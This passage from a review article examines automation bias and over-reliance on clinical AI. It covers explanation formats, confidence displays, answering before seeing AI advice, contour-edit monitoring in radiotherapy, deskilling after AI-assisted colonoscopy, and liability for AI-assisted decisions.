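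Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a tool, and less as they gain experience and see that its predictions are reliable. The study could not observe this change because it interviewed each clinician only once. Eleven of the clinicians had used only decision support without AI, and three had used no computerised decision support at all. Only two raised clinical experience as something that affects the need for explanations. The conclusion is still plausible, since a nurse who has followed up 200 alerts can judge the tool by its record. Even if it is right, a good record does little to show when the next error will come, so experienced users may stop reading explanations when they have also stopped checking the output.

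### Explanations with right and wrong advice

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians in the US, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some doctors saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led the AI to its diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

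| | Boxes on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly worked better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference could easily be due to chance, but each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate harm.

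The researchers also found that boxes made doctors agree with the AI faster, whether its advice was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes encouraged them to rely on the advice without checking it. Yet the doctors did not rate boxes as significantly more useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown their effect on behaviour. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, told RSNA that developers should consider carefully how each form of explanation might affect reliance.

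Every doctor in that experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than a diagnosis alone. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared AI output with and without an explanation. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with an AI score for each, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps. That group's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of the radiologists who saw only the scores (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

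Only seven of the X-rays showed a lesion, so each extra lesion a radiologist finds raises their balanced accuracy by about 7 points. If specificity stayed the same, the gain from heat maps would mean that every three radiologists together found about two more lesions. This is the best evidence for heat maps. The task suited them because lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, and a radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds. Balanced accuracy alone does not show whether radiologists followed more right advice, rejected more wrong advice, or both.

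In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not prevent the harm from biased predictions, and in the fetal ultrasound study they helped only some participants. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), which is about judging how far a cancer has spread, suggests that the most trusted explanation is not necessarily the one that exposes errors. Participants most trusted a format that resembled clinical reasoning. A different format let them verify individual lesions, but not the logic behind the AI's overall classification.

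### Explanations from a language model

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The table gives ranges because the researchers reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

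| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

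Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12 percentage points higher than the control group and 7 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues believe this is because the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists repeated about three in ten of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses whether they saw its reasoning or hardly any explanation.

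Part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this left out the cases where AI made the most difference. The study therefore gives good reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning to a list of five, but weaker reason to expect it to protect against errors.

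The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops considering others. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a list from a more accurate model might do better.

### What intensive care doctors looked at

Explanations could also help by prompting a doctor to look harder at suspicious advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), using the simulated intensive care unit where doctors rejected most unsafe doses. The screen showed each recommendation with four explanations at once, including a chart of the most influential inputs and examples from the data that had supposedly trained the AI.

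The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data paid more attention to the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, and almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. So there is no clear sign that explanations helped these doctors reject the unsafe doses, though the sample was too small to rule this out. The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so they could do little to expose bad advice.

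On average, the doctors rated the usefulness of explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But how useful they found a particular explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it. A vendor's survey showing that clinicians like its explanations is therefore weak evidence that they use them.

### Confidence displays

A stated probability helps when it separates cases where the AI is very likely to be right from cases where it is close to guessing. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 75. The AI reports 95% confidence in 60 of the cases and is right in 57 of them. It reports about 58% confidence in the other 40 and is right in 23. Suppose also that the doctor is equally accurate in both groups. If she follows the AI in the 60 confident cases and her own judgement in the rest, she can expect to be right in 57 + 30 = 87 cases,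 more than either would get right alone.

This works only if the percentages are calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 95% of the cases where it states 95%. If it stated 95% for all 100 cases, a doctor who trusted that figure would accept all 20 of its errors. Calibration alone is not enough, because an AI that stated 80% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the doctor decide which cases to check.

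In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to judge whether X-ray examinations of the arm or hand showed an abnormality. The participants saw a heat map first, and later the AI's verdict with a percentage confidence. The AI had performed well on laboratory test images, but it was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital.

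| Participants' average accuracy | Before AI | After the heat map | After the verdict and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Heat maps alone did not improve accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. Adding the verdict and percentage improved accuracy when the AI was right, but left it about 5 points below its starting level when the AI was wrong. The fall was larger among students (10 points) than among qualified radiographers (4 points). Participants always saw the heat map first, then the verdict and percentage together, so the separate effect of the percentage is unknown. Many viewed the X-rays on their phones, which may help explain their low accuracy.

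In one examination with an abnormality, the AI was wrong but stated a confidence of 99.3%. A well-calibrated tool would be wrong in about 7 of every 1,000 cases at that level, so one such error is weak evidence of poor calibration. But this AI was right in barely more than half of the examinations, so it should rarely have stated such high confidence. Confidence percentages that are accurate on a developer's images may be less accurate with another hospital's patients and equipment. A hospital can check this by collecting, for example, 200 outputs with a stated confidence of about 90% and counting how many were right, which should be roughly 180.

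Participants noticed that something was wrong with the AI. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. But lower trust is of little use if radiographers still can't tell which outputs to reject.

The experiment with 220 doctors also displayed confidence percentages, but the researchers chose them at random from between 65% and 94%, so a higher figure did not mean that the advice was more likely to be right. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with a typical X-ray only if the stated confidence was high, while boxes clearly helped radiologists more than a typical X-ray only if it was low. The researchers also drew the boxes more precisely at high confidence, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it suggests that the same percentage can affect specialists and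 non-specialists differently.

### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept advice. A common method is to make clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should weaken anchoring, because clinicians then form their first impression from the patient's data.

In the randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians used a customised GPT-4 either from the start or later. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, but physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped.

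The best order probably depends on how accurate the AI is, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the evidence on anchoring. GPT-4 scored well above unaided physicians in this trial, so a physician who anchored on its opinion would usually benefit. A radiologist would not benefit from anchoring on a tool that misses cancers she would have found alone. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians when the advice is wrong. It does show that late advice can do harm as well as good, since physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they consulted the AI as a second opinion.

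Answering first also allowed the physicians' answers to influence the AI's, because the physicians pasted theirs in with the case. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where GPT-4 had not seen a physician's answers. Its proposed next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers and 24% when it had not.

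A physician who suspects pneumonia and then sees pneumonia on the AI's list may take this as independent confirmation, even though the AI has partly repeated her own idea. Software could keep the two opinions independent by sending the model only the case and showing its opinion only after the physician has answered. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference of 57 seconds that was not statistically significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. These differences would add 19 to 31 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The added time would be much shorter for a radiologist who only has to click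 "normal" or "abnormal" before seeing the AI's marks.

Clinicians may also become attached to an answer once they have recorded it. In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists recorded their answers before seeing the advice, and then rarely adopted correct advice. No group saw the advice first, so recording an answer may not be the reason. But a hospital that introduces cognitive forcing to reduce over-reliance should also check whether under-reliance increases.

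### Trust-calibration training

Training in trust calibration should teach clinicians when to believe the AI. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested a very simple version with 20 physicians in Japan. Each read 20 medical histories that patients had entered into AI Monshin, a program that also produces a list of ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in half the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list.

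The question did not improve accuracy. These ten physicians were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 13 percentage points worse to 4 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely despite the small sample.

Their judgements about the AI were correct in 123 of 200 cases (61.5%). They recognised 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but only 36 of the 100 that did not. So they mostly assumed that the right diagnosis was on the list. Someone who always assumed this would have been correct in 50% of cases.

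The physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the list correctly and 20.8% when they had not. An easy case improves both results, because a physician who recognises appendicitis from the history can both name it and see that it is on the list. The difference therefore does not show that better calibration leads to better diagnosis.

Physicians who had answered the question also estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5% on average, compared with 45% among the others. The true figure was 50%, so the question may even have made trust less well calibrated, although the difference could be due to chance. The physicians never learned whether their judgements were right, which may explain why they did not improve. Sakamoto and colleagues note that in a successful earlier experiment with a drone simulator, participants received a warning when they were trusting the system too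 much.

Rainey and colleagues recommend showing trainees cases in which the AI is wrong, which manufacturers' demonstrations may leave out. This is sensible because clinicians can't learn to recognise errors they never see. But if many of the training cases contain errors, trainees would also need to be told how often the AI is wrong in practice. More training may still not be enough, since 20 hours of it did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice.

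### Checklists

A checklist prompts clinicians to examine things that they or the AI might overlook. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) asked 14 radiographers to interpret five X-ray examinations with an AI's heat maps, and then the same five again with a checklist. The checklist covered soft tissues, bones and joints, normal variations that can look like disease, and the AI's output.

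The radiographers made 51 correct diagnoses out of 70 without the checklist and 47 with it. Eleven scored the same both times, three scored lower and none scored higher. The overall change was not statistically significant. No group interpreted the images twice without a checklist, so second thoughts alone could have caused the few changes.

McLaughlin and colleagues' study can't show whether a checklist reduces over-reliance, because the AI was right on every examination they used. When the AI is always right, a checklist that makes people question it can only lead them away from the correct answer. The fall in three radiographers' scores may therefore reflect caution that would have helped them if the AI had been wrong. Most participants wanted improvements to the AI section of the checklist, and some asked for more information about the AI's diagnosis.

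### Comparing the remedies

The table starts with the remedy that has the strongest evidence.

| Remedy | Result when the AI was right | Result when the AI was wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes or heat maps | Boxes beat a typical X-ray by 7.5 points; heat maps alone did not help radiographers | No clear protection | Two randomised experiments with doctors, one of which found an overall gain over AI without heat maps |
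| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists followed more right diagnoses | Much better than a list of five, about the same as a single diagnosis | One randomised experiment, in which GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats |
| Answering before seeing the AI | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | One randomised trial, with no overall advantage over seeing the AI first |
| Percentage confidence | Improvement after verdict and percentage together | Slight fall in accuracy | No experiment here isolated a calibrated percentage |
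| Judging whether the AI is right | Physicians recognised 87% of good lists | They recognised 36% of bad lists | One study with 20 physicians and no gain in accuracy |
| Checklist | Four fewer correct diagnoses out of 70 | Not tested | One study with 14 radiographers and no comparison group |

Marking the location of a finding has the best evidence behind it, but mainly for helping clinicians use correct output. There is much less evidence on how to protect against wrong output. Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output is the most promising remedy for tasks where they often catch what the AI misses, such as reading mammograms. It directly targets anchoring and takes little time when the answer is a single click, but it still needs a trial that includes wrong advice.

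Confidence displays rank low more because they haven't been well tested than because there is evidence that they fail. Unlike a heat map or a checklist, a calibrated percentage shows how likely the AI is to be wrong in a particular case. Before showing the percentages to clinicians, a hospital can check them against its own patients' diagnoses.

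## How clinicians and AI can be tested together and monitored in use

A tool that is accurate on local patients may still mislead the nurses who use it, so a hospital has to test clinicians and the AI together. One overall result is not enough, because it depends on how often the AI was wrong during the test.

Suppose nurses working alone assess 75% of patients correctly. With an AI risk score, they assess 85% correctly when the score is good, 75% when it is mediocre and 35% when it is poor. In a hospital where the score is good for 80% of patients, mediocre for 15% and poor for 5%, the nurses' overall accuracy rises to 81%. In another hospital, where the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, it falls to 73%, below their accuracy without AI. A developer who reported only the 81% would give the second hospital no warning of this. Reporting the nurses' accuracy separately for good, mediocre and poor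 scores would let that hospital estimate the effect on its own patients.

### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

A 2025 experiment tested nurses in this way. It was published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). The researchers describe their results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

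The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. The experiment had four conditions:

- no AI;
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- AI annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs;
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

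A fall of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants told the two groups of patients apart. Suppose that, without AI, average concern was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A fall of 100% would close it, so the ratings would no longer help anyone decide whom to see first. A fall of 120% would reverse it, and participants would worry more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

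Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so they too could mislead.

Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would not have revealed this problem. The AI struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own, but participants consistently misjudged these cases when they saw misleading predictions. A hospital with only the separate results might have expected participants to correct the AI's errors. Further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

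The 120% figure describes the most misleading predictions, not the tool's average effect. It must also depend on very few patients, because there were only ten cases. Almost all the participants were students, and they assessed records instead of examining patients. The experiment is therefore better evidence that misleading predictions can cancel out nurses' judgement than of how often this happens on a ward.

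The researchers propose that tests should, at a minimum, measure people and AI together and include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. To do this, a developer can run the AI on stored cases with known outcomes, sort the cases by how close the AI's output was to the outcome, and choose some from each part of the range. Clinicians similar to the intended users then assess the chosen cases with and without AI, and the developer reports the results for each part of the range separately.

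AI Frontiers adds that developers should not rely on fixing failures as tests reveal them, because no test covers every situation and a fix can introduce new faults. The researchers would also test whether clinicians can recognise and recover from unpredicted errors. They concede that their method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They have an interest in the method's adoption because they are developing software to make it easier.

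### What developers should report and check

After tests on past cases, the next step is usually a small study in actual care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report from such a study. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, reflects a consensus among 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. The table lists the items most relevant to how clinicians use a tool.

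| Topic | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited the clinicians, how experienced the clinicians were and what training they had |
| AI system | Its version, its input data, how it handles missing data and how it presents its output |
| Use | When clinicians saw the output, who made the final decision and how closely they followed the intended procedure |
| Agreement | How often clinicians agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice and when it changed their minds |
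| Errors | Errors by the AI, the other software and the users, with their frequency, apparent causes and possible harm |
| Human factors | How usable the tool was and how users' performance changed with practice |
| Changes | Any change to the AI during the study, with its date, reason and effect |

After disagreeing about several points, the experts decided that clinicians are study participants, just as patients are, because a user's experience can affect how well a tool works. They made a comparison group optional, since these studies are usually too small to show a benefit. They also allowed developers to improve the AI during the study, although such changes would make the result of a large trial hard to interpret.

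Vasey and colleagues left trust off their guideline's list because there was no accepted way to measure it in clinical AI, but they stress that trust changes as clinicians gain experience and affects how much influence the AI has. A study can therefore follow the guideline completely without measuring whether clinicians' trust matches the AI's reliability. Researchers can partly fill this gap by reporting clinicians' agreement with the AI separately for correct and incorrect output.

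DECIDE-AI covers how studies are reported, not how they are conducted, so researchers who did not examine how performance changed with practice can comply by saying so and explaining why.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, with the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average, the studies reported 85% of the generic items, such as objectives and funding, but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. None cited DECIDE-AI, which is partly excusable because ten had appeared by the end of May 2022, the month the guideline was published. The review also accepted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent, so in some of the studies clinicians may never have used the AI's output.

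A more recent guide addresses manufacturers and the people who assess their products. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises this guide, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues. Two of its seven authors also worked on DECIDE-AI. They identify seven risks:

- users misunderstand the output;
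- users trust the tool too much or too little;
- users adopt its output without checking (automation bias);
- users lose skills;
- the technology causes stress;
- use spreads beyond the intended purpose ("indication creep");
- errors follow a change to the system or a switch between operating modes.

Indication creep might begin when doctors use a tool approved for adults on a tall fifteen-year-old, and then on younger children. No single decision seems reckless, but the tool's test results no longer apply.

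Mathias and colleagues want manufacturers to define who will use a device, where, and how tasks are divided between the person and the AI. They also recommend clear output that suits the workflow, training where necessary, and a safe fallback if the system fails. After a product goes on sale, manufacturers should watch for misuse and over-reliance, correct them, and tell users about software changes. These recommendations cover more of a product's life than DECIDE-AI does, but they are general. Manufacturers still have to decide, for example, how much over-reliance is acceptable. The researchers have not yet tried the recommendations in pilot projects.

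### Comparing AI contours with the approved version

Radiotherapy departments can monitor clinicians' reliance on AI unusually well because they keep both the AI's contours and the versions that clinicians correct and approve. Software can then measure how much the clinician changed the contours for each patient.

The most common measure is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical contours:

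Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume of AI contour + volume of approved contour)

If the AI's contour of a bladder encloses 100 cm³, the approved contour encloses 120 cm³, and the two share 99 cm³, the score is (2 × 99) ÷ (100 + 120) = 0.90.

An AI contour of a large organ can get a high overlap score despite an important error. If the AI omits 20 cm³ of a 1,000 cm³ organ, the score is still 0.99, even if the missing part lies next to the tumour. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) warns that such measures have limited clinical relevance and depend on the size of the structure. It recommends also calculating how errors would change the radiation dose, and having a clinician look at every contour.

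A control chart can show when Dice scores depart from their usual range. The department first collects scores from a period when staff were checking carefully. If these scores have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the conventional limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean:

lower limit = 0.85 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.73

upper limit = 0.85 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.97

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 3 patients in 1,000 fall outside these limits by chance. A score below 0.73 means the clinician edited unusually heavily, perhaps because a metal hip distorted the scan. A score above 0.97 means the clinician changed almost nothing.

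A gradual drift is harder to see. If staff began to edit less and the mean score rose to 0.90, only about 4% of patients would score above 0.97. Such a drift is detectable sooner in averages, because they vary less than single scores. The limits for the average score of nine patients are 0.81 and 0.89, and about three-quarters of these averages would exceed 0.89 after the drift.

The method works badly when scores are close to 1. With a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper limit would be 1.04, which no score can reach. In that case, the share of image slices that staff leave unedited is a more useful measure.

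### Why high agreement is ambiguous

When radiologists began rejecting fewer AI findings of blood clots, the figures could not show whether the AI was usually right or the radiologists had stopped checking. A high Dice score, which means the AI's contour closely overlaps the approved one, is ambiguous in the same way. One way to find out is blind re-reading, where experts draw a sample of contours from scratch without seeing either version.

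Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023), in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, did this after their hospital introduced AI for MRI-guided pelvic radiotherapy. They tested the AI on 20 past patients, then followed the first 30 patients for whom it was used clinically. Three expert planners also drew their own contours for ten patients from before the AI was introduced and ten from after. The table gives Dice scores, except in the column for unedited slices.

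| Organ | AI and past contours | AI and approved contours, in use | Slices left unedited | Approved and expert contours, before AI | Approved and expert contours, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 96% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.98 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 0.87 | 0.98 | 68% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

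The approved contours were much closer to the AI's than past contours had been. Two people can outline the same rectum slightly differently and both be right, so a planner who sees an acceptable outline has no reason to redraw it. The closer match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that planners were careless.

The comparison with the experts is more informative. Agreement rose slightly for the femoral heads and the bladder and fell slightly for the rectum, though the fall was not statistically significant. An experienced planner who reviewed the approved contours found errors in four slices, from two patients, all of low potential importance. The maximum doses to the bladder and rectum did not move significantly closer to or further from those based on the experts' contours.

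Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias occurred but did little harm to treatment planning. This is reasonable for the 30 patients studied, but although no serious errors were found among them, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The rectum also deserves further checks, because it had the lowest agreement with the experts, yet planners left two-thirds of its slices unedited.

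Departments can also track how much each clinician edits the AI's output. The conference poster *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* describes how Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues monitored four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus who corrected contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. The team measured the edits with the surface Dice score, which compares the surfaces of two contours instead of their volumes and so better reflects the amount of editing.

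In routine work, the radiographers edited 13 of 14 structures less than staff had when the centre first evaluated the software. Only one of the four radiographers still made similar corrections to the brain. The researchers showed the radiographers interim results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means far more editing.

Doolan and colleagues interpret this as reduced automation bias. The feedback probably changed this radiographer's behaviour, but they do not report in the poster whether the contours improved. Someone who has just learned that colleagues are measuring their edits may make unnecessary ones. The Royal College of Radiologists advises editing a contour only if the change will affect treatment, and warns against edits that merely make it look hand-drawn. Ten days is also too short to show whether the change lasted.

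A blind review of this radiographer's contours from before and after July could have settled whether the extra editing helped. The review need not cover every patient, but a small sample can easily miss serious errors. If 5% of approved contours contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, while a sample of 60 has a 5% chance.

A department can also deliberately add errors to some AI contours and count how many of them staff correct, provided that someone removes the remaining errors before treatment. This measures vigilance directly, but staff may check more carefully if they know about the test.

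Outside radiotherapy, the sample should include cases where the AI raised no alert. Karraz and Shahin describe a chest X-ray tool that misses 5% of lung nodules, in a department where radiologists must record their own opinion before viewing any finding that the AI has flagged. This rule doesn't help patients whose nodules the AI misses, because it applies only when the AI flags something. They also expect clinicians to trust the absence of an alert more as a tool builds up a good record. They argue that asking for an independent opinion cannot solve this problem, but it could if radiologists recorded one for every X-ray.

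Monitoring also has to distinguish a change in the staff from a change in the AI. A new scanner or a software update can make an AI less accurate. Staff may not report an error that gradually becomes more common, a problem the Royal College of Radiologists calls review fatigue. The College recommends testing the AI on a stored set of local scans at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system. If the test results are stable but staff edit the AI's output less, the change is probably in the staff. If the AI has become worse and staff edit no more than before, they may be missing its new errors.

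### Loss of skill

Clinicians who check AI output carefully may still become worse at working without it. This matters if the software fails or they move to a hospital that does not have it. This loss of skill may also make them less able to catch the AI's errors.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a prominent study of this risk, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

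*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

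These results are worrying because finding adenomas helps to prevent cancer, and each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI, so the fall may have another cause. The patients may have differed, for example if endoscopists began using AI mainly for people with a higher risk of adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. A heavier workload could have reduced detection even if nobody had lost skill.

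The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres that had initially found more adenomas. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Three months is too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a habit of waiting for the AI's marks. The difference hardly matters to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit may be easier to reverse.

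Learning with AI may have the opposite effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later colonoscopies of endoscopists who had trained with AI and those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group did better on quality measures. However, the study included only six endoscopists, so individual differences could explain the result. It also studied people acquiring a skill, so it doesn't show whether experts might lose one.

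*Augmentation or erosion*, published in October 2026, searched the literature and found direct evidence of lost skill in only the Polish study. A more convincing study would introduce AI first at randomly chosen centres and measure clinicians' unaided performance at all centres for at least a year.

Hospitals can use existing records to look for a loss of skill. Norway's endoscopy registry, for example, records the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 mm, which *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes as a substitute for the adenoma rate. Such records are more useful for departments than for individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each of the two periods it compares.

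The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that radiotherapy clinicians may need to draw some contours by hand to maintain their skills, and it wants trainees to have the same opportunity. If a department randomly chose which patients to contour by hand, it could also test the results. Experts could check whether the quality of the manual contours had fallen, and software could compare them with AI contours that the clinician had not seen.

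### Review that loosens in stages

Thorough review takes time, so a hospital might reduce it as evidence about a tool accumulates. A pilot in Utah follows this approach for a system that goes beyond decision support. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

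| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

This is a sensible place to start because the choice of drugs is limited, so most mistakes should do little harm. The numbers of patients are only moderately reassuring about rare errors. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, or about 0.6% if they find none in 500.

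Both estimates assume the physicians notice every serious error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve it out of habit, so a high approval rate is as ambiguous as a high Dice score. For a random sample of patients, the physician could instead choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

The weekly sample also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions had a serious error, physicians would find one only about every five weeks. They could find problems sooner by also examining every case in which a patient reported a bad reaction or returned without improvement.

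Reaching a fixed number of patients is a weak reason to relax review if many of their prescriptions needed correction. It would be safer to also require a low error rate before each stage, and to return to full review after a software update or if the AI starts treating a different group of patients.

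## Who answers when AI-assisted care goes wrong

The usual rule is that the clinician makes the final decision and therefore answers for it. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes NHS England guidance under which a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, even if AI supported it. In the US, the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want AI to keep a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board (2026).

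Under the rule, patients know whom to ask for an explanation, and clinicians have a reason to check the AI's output. But the rule protects patients only if clinicians catch most of the AI's errors.

### How many errors get through

If an AI tool is wrong for 5% of patients, or 50 in every 1,000, the number of those errors that clinicians miss depends on who is on duty.

| Share of AI errors the clinician catches | Errors that get through per 1,000 patients |
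|---|---|
| 20% | 40 (4%) |
| 50% | 25 (2.5%) |
| 83% | 8 or 9 (0.85%) |
| 90% | 5 (0.5%) |

The two middle rates come from experiments. Nurses and physicians rejected half of the wrong recommendations in written cases, and intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. The rates would differ for other tools and errors, but a wide range is realistic.

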